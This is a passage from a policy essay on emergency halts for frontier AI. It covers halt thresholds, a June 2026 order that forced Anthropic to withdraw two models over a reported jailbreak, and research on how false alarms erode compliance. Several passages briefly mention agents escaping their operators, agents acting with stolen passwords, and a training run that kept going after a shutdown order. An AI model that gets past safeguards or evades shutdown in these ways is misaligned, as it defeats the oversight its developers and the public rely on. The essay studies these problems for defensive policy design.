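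A limit can also be too loose. After 1997, US exchanges raised their first limit to 10 per cent. In May 2010 the market fell by about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the limit to 7 per cent. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) presents a model suggesting that no single limit suits every market. In the model, a tight limit works best when a later shock is fairly likely and many people are selling early because they fear it. If the shock is unlikely, a tight limit can encourage early selling by capping what early sellers lose.

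The hypothetical AI plan has the same weakness as China's stock-market circuit breaker, because its two thresholds are too close together. It stops all research at 5 per cent and public access at 9 per cent. If evidence of a real danger accumulated at 0.5 nats an hour, the plan would go from the first halt to the second in about an hour and a half. A designer could widen the gap by requiring separate evidence that the public version of the model is affected before stopping public access.

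### Whether developers would hurry before a halt

A developer that has saved its progress in a training run has less reason than a trader to rush before a short halt, because the halt would only delay the run. But if a government seemed likely to ban new training for six months while leaving finished models in use, every developer would have a reason to finish its current run first, perhaps by skipping safety tests. The prospect of a halt would then make the work more dangerous just as the warnings were growing.

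Work could also move elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders shift from the main market to a smaller one before a halt that applies to both. A developer might similarly move a run to another country, or to a cluster that regulators watch less closely. Customers who expected to lose one model might switch to a rival's model with weaker monitoring.

We can only guess whether AI developers would do any of this. OpenAI's pauses provide little evidence, because the company imposed them on itself and could choose the timing.

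A designer can still give developers less reason to rush to finish training before a halt. The halt could also cover models that finished training while a warning was under review, so that developers gained nothing by finishing before it began. The authorities could also forbid new or larger runs during the review, which would cost less than stopping existing ones. Publishing a running score of how close a halt is would probably be unwise, since developers could use it to time their rush. The rules for halts should be public, so that people can challenge a halt that breaks them.

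### When to skip steps

Small stops may be too weak against a danger that is fast or spreading. About 1,200 agents took part in the July incident, and pausing one would have left the rest with the same message board and stolen passwords. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader switches and more coordination. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and payment services could slow the agent's spread by checking that their customers are real people.

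A designer can use the threshold formula to help decide when to skip a step, by comparing the extra cost of a wider halt with the extra harm it would prevent. In the invented plan, stopping all research costs $4.9 million more than stopping one run. If stopping the run would prevent $90 million of the $100 million in damage, the wider halt would prevent only the other $10 million, so it is justified only if the probability of danger is at least about 33 per cent. Now suppose that the potential damage is the same, but the agents have stolen passwords and can carry on from other runs, so stopping one run would prevent only $10 million of it. The wider halt would then prevent another $90 million, and a probability of about 5 per cent would be enough to justify it.

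Trying the steps in order also takes time. If each takes half an hour to carry out and check, three steps take 90 minutes, more than half the time available on 19 July. A designer should therefore let responders go straight to a wider halt when there is too little time to try a narrow one first, or when nobody knows where all the copies of an agent are. A failed narrow stop should also trigger the next step automatically. On 20 September, for example, a rule could have cut off the whole cluster's network access if the run was still going five minutes after the shutdown order.

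Responders can then do the reverse, stopping a lot at once and releasing whatever they can show to be safe, as OpenAI did after the breach. A wide halt needn't be expensive if it is short. If a week without research costs $5 million and the cost is spread evenly, one hour costs about $30,000. That is less than the cost of stopping a single run for a day, and the halt would be justified if the probability of danger were at least about 0.03 per cent. Restarting everything would add to the cost, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher.

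Public access is harder to treat this way, because an hour without a model can do lasting damage to a customer who has no backup. Responders should go straight to stopping public access only if they have evidence that the public version is dangerous, or if a tested fallback is ready.

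## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within five hours. Officials acted on a warning that Anthropic disputed from the start, so the case is a real example of a fast halt on an ambiguous warning.

### From the warning to the withdrawal

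Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

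Researchers at Amazon found one within days. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the government learned of it on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The NSA replied that it believed somebody could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

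Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the times for Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything. A White House official says in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

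In the letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users' access.

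The restart was much slower than the halt. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The complete halt had come about a day after Jassy's call, and it lasted about 18 days for most users.

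### Where the accounts of the calls conflict

The table combines statements that officials, Anthropic and unnamed people close to each side gave to reporters. These statements appear in Axios' account of the takedown, Axios' *They screwed us* and a summary by The AI Daily Brief.

| Question | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
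| When did the talks begin? | Early on Friday, and they went on for hours | Officials first asked for Amodei at about noon, and he was on a call within 75 minutes |
| What did officials ask for? | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | Yes, it said at the outset that this was not a real issue | No, it was willing to resolve the issue |

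Some of this may be a difference of interpretation. A company that asks for more time hasn't refused, but an official who wants the model off that afternoon may take the request as a refusal. The dispute over timing is harder to explain that way. If officials spent the morning asking for help, Anthropic had far more than 90 minutes' warning. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article by Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, concludes that no public evidence shows which side is right.

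### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

Officials may also have had a more urgent worry, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government suspected this, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

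Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, called the jailbreak narrow. It said that the demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

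Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic had picked her to read it and also ran the tests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be better evidence if it came directly from CAISI.

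The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's tests suggest that the flaws Amazon reported gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The NSA reportedly believed that someone could remove Fable's guardrails, which might expose hacking abilities that no other public model had. If the NSA had good evidence of that, Anthropic's comparison doesn't address its concern. As of 30 June, however, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

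Anthropic's account has a weakness too. It described what the jailbreak unlocked as routine defensive work, but its later list of uses that Fable's classifiers should block includes exploit development among the high-risk ones. The demonstration in Amazon's report was a mild example, since much weaker models could reproduce it, but it seems closer to the uses that should be blocked than Anthropic's description suggests.

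The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This doesn't settle whether the order was justified, because the classifier may have removed a real danger or just given officials a reason to back down. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing the risks "now presented" by the models, which fits either explanation. Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence about Amazon's report, but outsiders can't tell whether this was a false halt without the NSA's evidence.

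### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground a factual basis, but it says that using these grounds to restrict all foreign persons worldwide is unprecedented.

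Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

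The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply strained, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He finds the legal authority plausible and thinks the case for a blanket ban would depend on whether Fable's safeguards were inadequate.

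No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

### How well the order was designed

The government had about a day to check the warning, and Anthropic, by its own account, had a little over four hours between the first demand and the letter. Whether that was too short depends on who else knew about the jailbreak. Every hour mattered if a hostile group was already using it, but if only Amazon, Anthropic and a few others knew, another day or two would probably have added little risk. That would have been enough time for the most useful check available, which was to try the same tasks on other public models. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already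 confirmed GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed, and government testers could have repeated the comparison over the weekend.

That check matters because a halt prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do anyway. If they could do 95 per cent of the damage with other models, the odds of danger needed to justify the halt would be 20 times as high. In a letter to Lutnick, four House members from both parties asked whether other public models had the same capability, what evidence he had required, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

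The government has still not explained its standard of evidence in any detail. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later praised the original safeguards, which would be odd if CAISI had judged the danger serious before the order. Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

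The warning had no independent confirmation of the kind radar can give when a satellite warns of a missile. The NSA's review of Amazon's findings could reveal a mistake in Amazon's reasoning, but it wasn't a second source of evidence. At least five other companies called officials, but Axios doesn't report whether any had tested Fable.

Amazon's motives are unclear because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. According to another article in Fortune (2026), Amazon owed more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon therefore had a lot to lose by reporting the flaw, which makes a malicious report less likely but doesn't make the flaw any more serious.

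The order was much too broad for its stated purpose. It was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off Americans as well. Either nobody had checked whether Anthropic could tell the two groups apart, or officials knew it couldn't and went ahead. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the warning was about Fable's safeguards and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models throughout.

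Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but his restrictions applied "until further notice", with no expiry date. Krikorian objects that there was no independent review and no way to contest the order's scope. A time limit would have helped only if it was short, because the halt ended well within the 45 days that the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow for a first order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

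### What the halt cost

Most of the evidence of harm from the order comes from complaints rather than measurements. Legion, which builds AI tools for lawyers, said that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Such dependence would be surprising, since the model had been available for only three days, and Legion had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to win a lawsuit. But a similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do far more damage.

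Cyber defenders objected most strongly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. They said the ban had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it.

Krikorian reports that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. He also says that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws, so 18 days without a tool for finding them may have delayed fewer repairs than the figure of 271 suggests.

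Allied countries lost access without having any say. British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a White House memorandum issued a week earlier had said no company should be able to disable an AI system that US national security staff depend on; the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments in much the same way.

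Defenders of the order blamed Anthropic. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Amodei had brought it on himself through "fear mongering" about AI. Even Krikorian, who called the shutdown reckless, was inclined to believe officials who said the models' hacking abilities were a real threat.

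### The quarrel behind the order

Anthropic and the government were already in dispute before the order. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. A couple of weeks before the order, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

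A White House official said that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated to the June order. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Because of these disputes, officials may have trusted Anthropic's assurances less, and Anthropic may have been quicker to see the warning as an attack. Nobody can tell from this case how the government would have treated a company it trusted, or how such a company would have responded.

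The case also cannot show how a government would stop a training run. When a government cuts off access to a released model, customers complain immediately, and outsiders can partly test the competing claims that follow. A training run has no public users, and outsiders might not know that the government had halted it.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. The episode still affects users, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

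Other developers noticed the order, and in late June OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

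Anthropic also drafted a shared scale for jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops and it gets a 0. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would get a 0 because security scanners already detect that flaw.

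If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get a 0 as well. Had both sides used the scale on 12 June, they would have focused on whether other models could do the same, which they could have tested within hours. The scale is less suited to the NSA's reported concern that a small bypass might lead to a larger one. Reviewers can raise a jailbreak's score if combining it with others makes it worse, but that is a matter of judgement.

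The draft also doesn't say what level would justify a government halt, or who decides when the developer and the government disagree about a score. Gleave, who has tested models for several developers, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. That gives officials some reason not to leave the scoring to the developer.

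Anthropic says it will start emergency measures against the worst jailbreaks as soon as somebody has confirmed their severity. This is the opposite default to OpenAI's 30-minute rule. In another dispute like the one in June, the model would keep running while the two sides argued about the score, unless the government again ordered a halt.

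## How repeated false alarms affect compliance and legitimacy

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, although it thought the order was wrong. It might not obey a fifth such order as quickly, because repeated false alarms may make people respond less to later warnings. There have been too few AI halts to measure this cry-wolf effect directly, and there is conflicting evidence from tornado sirens, hurricane evacuations, air traffic control and laboratory experiments.

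### Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early laboratory work on false alarms, published in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They tended to be less afraid the second time. In one set-up, he gave three staged warnings before the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning came. He then tried to separate the effect of a false alarm on fear from its effect on protective behaviour, since a person can be less afraid and still take the precaution.

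A company faces something closer to a decision about money than to fear of a shock. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 per cent. A computer aid recommended salting at a 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent chance, depending on the group.

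When the aid recommended salting at a 10 per cent chance of freezing, 68 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 64 per cent at a 20 per cent threshold. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the students who got the extra false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and lost more money. Some of their disobedience was sensible, because salting at a 10 per cent chance wasn't worth the money. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to compliance. At 40 per cent, the aid missed too many freezes, and decisions got worse again.

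Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people had taken shelter, so it is an inference that false alarms made them less likely to do so.

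In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within about a month of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, asked what people had done, and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with nearly 40 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But only 11 per cent of the households they tried to survey took part, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

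### Evidence that people keep responding

In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha in July and Fran in September. Both hit North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts (*Crying Wolf*, Dow 1998). Of those interviewed, 42 per cent had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, while 76 per cent had made the same choice both times.

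Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a small cry-wolf effect. But few people gave earlier false alarms as a reason for staying in future. Of the 21 per cent who said they wouldn't leave for another hurricane, most thought their home was safe, and 81 per cent had already stayed for both storms. People relied on officials less than the evacuation figures suggest. More people named the Weather Channel than the governor's office as their most reliable source, and of those who said their next decision would "depend", under 2 per cent said it would depend on an official order.

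*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, studied responses to tornado warnings through four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, but people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 38 per cent said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Respondents reported feeling much more relief than anger after a false alarm.

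Air traffic controllers also seem to cope well with false alarms. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records of 495 such alerts, 45 per cent of them false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers ignored more alerts at centres where more were false, but there was no sign that they ignored the true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

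### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have measured both actual false alarms and people's perceptions of them, and the two are almost unrelated. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39 per cent on average, when it was about 87 per cent. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the official ratio was over 50 per cent in most places.

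People's beliefs about how often a warning system errs still seem to affect their trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that people who thought the tornado-warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Their 2013 conference paper of the same name describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. The errors include missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so an authority can't protect its reputation just by warning less.

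That leaves a contradiction, because Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms acted more. Perhaps people who pay attention to warnings both notice the false ones and take the next one seriously. Their finding about actual false alarms is also weaker than it looks, because the false-alarm ratios they studied varied too little for a real effect to be easy to see. Most counties had very high ratios, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning had been false.

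People also judge a false alarm by its cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described a warning with no good reason behind it, and some of them suspected a lie. South Carolina's residents could see on television that Bertha and Fran were real storms that had turned away and done damage farther up the coast. A false halt on an AI model has no such visible damage to show that the danger was real, so the person who ordered it has to explain how close the danger came, often to people who can't see the evidence.

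The burden of obeying also matters. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while evacuating for a hurricane takes a day or more. Hilton Head, one of the two resorts, has a single road out, which jammed during Bertha. Some people there put off leaving and then found that they no longer needed to. Halting a single test is more like sheltering, and halting all research is more like evacuating, so repeated false halts should do less damage if they are small.

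The studies also don't cover false-alarm rates as high as those AI halts may have. At a cost ratio of 10,000, 99.6 per cent of the halts under the best policy in the earlier weekly example were false. Air traffic control has occasionally come close to that rate. Experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African airspace to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Controllers who coped with 45 per cent might not cope as well with that rate. However, the halts would be rare. The stricter weekly design would produce two or three a year, about as many as the tornado warnings in the counties Lim and colleagues studied.

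### Obeying the alarm and trusting the silence

The researcher Joachim Meyer divided people's dependence on a warning system into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. A pilot with high compliance turns away as soon as an alert sounds, while one with high reliance stops scanning the sky because no alert has sounded.

In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had people steer a cursor while an automatic aid monitored a simulated system for faults. Missed faults seemed to affect only reliance, as you might expect, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, perhaps because an aid that is visibly wrong looks unreliable in every respect.

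Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that as a cockpit alert became more prone to false alarms, student pilots complied with it less but did better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. Presumably they were giving the alert less attention. An AI company's on-call engineers could also start giving less attention to an alarm that is often false, and on a normal day this would make them look more productive.

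One of the earlier weekly designs has a low threshold and a 99 per cent hit rate, and another has a stricter threshold and a 93 per cent hit rate. A week without an alarm is about five times as likely to hide a danger under the stricter design. This difference matters a great deal if the company relies on such weeks as grounds for giving an agent more access, but it hardly matters if staff keep looking for trouble anyway, as the controllers did.

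Hospital staff can start to ignore alarms when too many are needless. Barbara Drew and colleagues counted about 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive-care units in San Francisco in 2013. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that year that 85 to 99 per cent of alarm signals needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. Staff had turned alarms down, switched them off or stopped noticing them, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly after two hours with many needless alarms.

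A nurse may hear more alarms in a day than an AI company would have halts in ten years, so alarm fatigue mainly threatens the response to the alerts that come before a halt, particularly among on-call staff at night. Even a modest share of needless alerts adds up, and the share can be high. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts in the United States were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. No public evidence shows whether earlier false alerts had made OpenAI's on-call staff sceptical of the alert on 27 June, but an investigator would want to know.

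### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready.

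Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later read thousands of tweets from that morning. Before the correction, people mostly tried to understand the warning, pass it on and find out whether it was true. Afterwards they also denounced whoever was responsible and wrote that they couldn't trust the authorities. Some complained that they hadn't known what to do.

The tweets suggest that much of the anger was about carelessness and about delay, which the agency could have avoided even after the mistake, but they can't show how many people would ignore the next alert. People have less reason to blame anyone when a hurricane turns away. The public could react to a false AI halt in either way, depending on whether officials had a decent reason for it and how quickly they ended it once they knew it was unnecessary.

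### Fair procedure

Here, an authority is legitimate if people think they ought to obey it even when they dislike its decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about their dealings with the police and the courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who thought an authority followed fair procedures were more likely to see it as legitimate. Those who saw it as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their view of its legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought punishment was.

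In Tyler's account, people judge a procedure by whether they could put their case, whether the decision-maker was neutral and consistent, and whether officials treated them with respect and seemed sincere. They can judge it fair even when the decision goes against them, which is encouraging for someone designing a halt that will usually turn out to be a false alarm. However, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that most of the evidence is correlational. People who already respect the law may be more willing to call its procedures fair.

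The June order fared poorly by Tyler's standards. Anthropic says it had little chance to argue its case, the letter gave no reasons, and the two sides were already quarrelling. Anthropic would probably have objected to any order to withdraw its newest model. But it could object to this order's procedure as well as its substance, and customers with no view about the jailbreak could object to the procedure too.

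A government can't hold a hearing before a halt that has to take effect in an hour, but it can state its reasons in the order and hear the company within days without delaying the halt. The provisional order in the FRONTIER Act works roughly like this, although a company that has just lost a month's work may not consider the department's own hearing officer neutral. If the halt is based on secret intelligence, the company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, so officials might let an independent person with a security clearance examine it on the company's behalf.

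### When the audience is a company with lawyers

A householder who stops believing tornado sirens ignores them. A frontier developer that stops believing emergency halts are warranted has more options, and more reason to weigh whether to comply, since a false halt may lose it customers or let a rival catch up.

The daily fines in the two House bills make open defiance unlikely while the developer operates in the country that ordered the halt. The developer can sue, and every false halt would give its lawyers another example to show a judge, even if the halt continues during the lawsuit. A developer that expects more halts can put its next cluster in another country. That takes too long to escape a particular order, but it may put the model out of reach of orders issued two years later.

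Developers can respond to false alarms by reporting less, which is quick and hard to notice. Much of the evidence for a halt comes from the developer's own logs and staff. If reporting an odd but harmless result leads to a week's stoppage, managers will learn to investigate privately before they report. They may do this without breaking any rule, because somebody has to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. The government would then receive fewer warnings and could take this as a sign that AI development was getting safer.

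Several companies can also lobby together to repeal the law. Compliance among householders falls gradually as individuals stop heeding alarms, but a single vote can repeal a law, perhaps after one expensive mistake that affected every developer. A false halt of all the companies would give them a shared reason to lobby, while a false halt of just one might even please its rivals.

Developers are easier to deal with than the public in one respect, because, like the air traffic controllers, they have their own information and can judge each warning on its merits. A developer whose own staff can see an agent breaking into a hospital has strong reason to stop it, however many false alarms there have been. Past false halts will therefore do the most damage when a warning is ambiguous, which is when a government most needs developers to believe it.

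There is a little evidence that fair treatment affects companies too. In a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But a nursing home has far less to gain from resisting its regulator than an AI developer has, and it can't move abroad. I would be surprised if fair treatment had no effect on developers, but I wouldn't count on it to outweigh a lost product launch.

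### What lost compliance does to the choice of threshold

Suppose that every false halt cuts compliance with later halts by 3 per cent. A halt now protects people only if the monitor catches the danger and the developer obeys:

protection = hit rate × (1 − loss per false halt)^(number of false halts)

| | Low threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 93% |
| False halts a year | 12 | 3.5 |
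| Compliance after a year | 69% | 90% |
| Protection after a year | 69% | 84% |

The low threshold catches more dangers but ends the year stopping fewer of them. To find where the two designs are equal, set their protection equal and divide. The low threshold has 8.5 more false halts, so

(1 − loss)^8.5 = 0.93 / 0.99

which gives a loss of about 0.7 per cent. If each false halt costs more compliance than that, the strict threshold gives better protection by the end of the year.

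The 3 per cent figure is invented, but it can also be read as the chance that each false halt gets the whole system repealed, which fits developers better. The average protection after a year is the same under this reading, but compliance would be either full or zero.

The example assumes that compliance never recovers. If half of any lost compliance returned within six months, protection would settle at about 79 per cent for the low threshold and 86 per cent for the strict one. If half returned within a month, the low threshold would give more protection, about 95 per cent compared with 92. Quick recovery therefore helps a designer as much as a better monitor does, but nobody has measured how fast compliance with a halt recovers.

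It also assumes that an ignored halt gives no protection. A developer that disobeys an order to stop may still slow down or watch its agents more closely. If that gave half the protection of a full halt, the break-even loss would rise from 0.7 to about 1.6 per cent.

None of the studies above could detect losses this small. With 271 interviews, the margin of sampling error on Dow's evacuation rates is about six percentage points. A finding of no obvious cry-wolf effect is therefore compatible with no loss at all, or with a loss several times larger than the one that reverses the choice of threshold.

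Lost compliance can also go into the threshold formula as part of the harm from a false halt. If a real danger arises about once in 19 years, and missing it does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless stoppage, then a 3 per cent loss of compliance that lasts a year does about 15 times as much harm as the stoppage. Including this loss lowers the effective ratio to roughly 600, and the best policy then causes two or three false halts a year instead of 12. This matters for the argument that enormous stakes justify a very low threshold, because a larger catastrophe also makes it more important that developers still obey the halt meant to prevent it.

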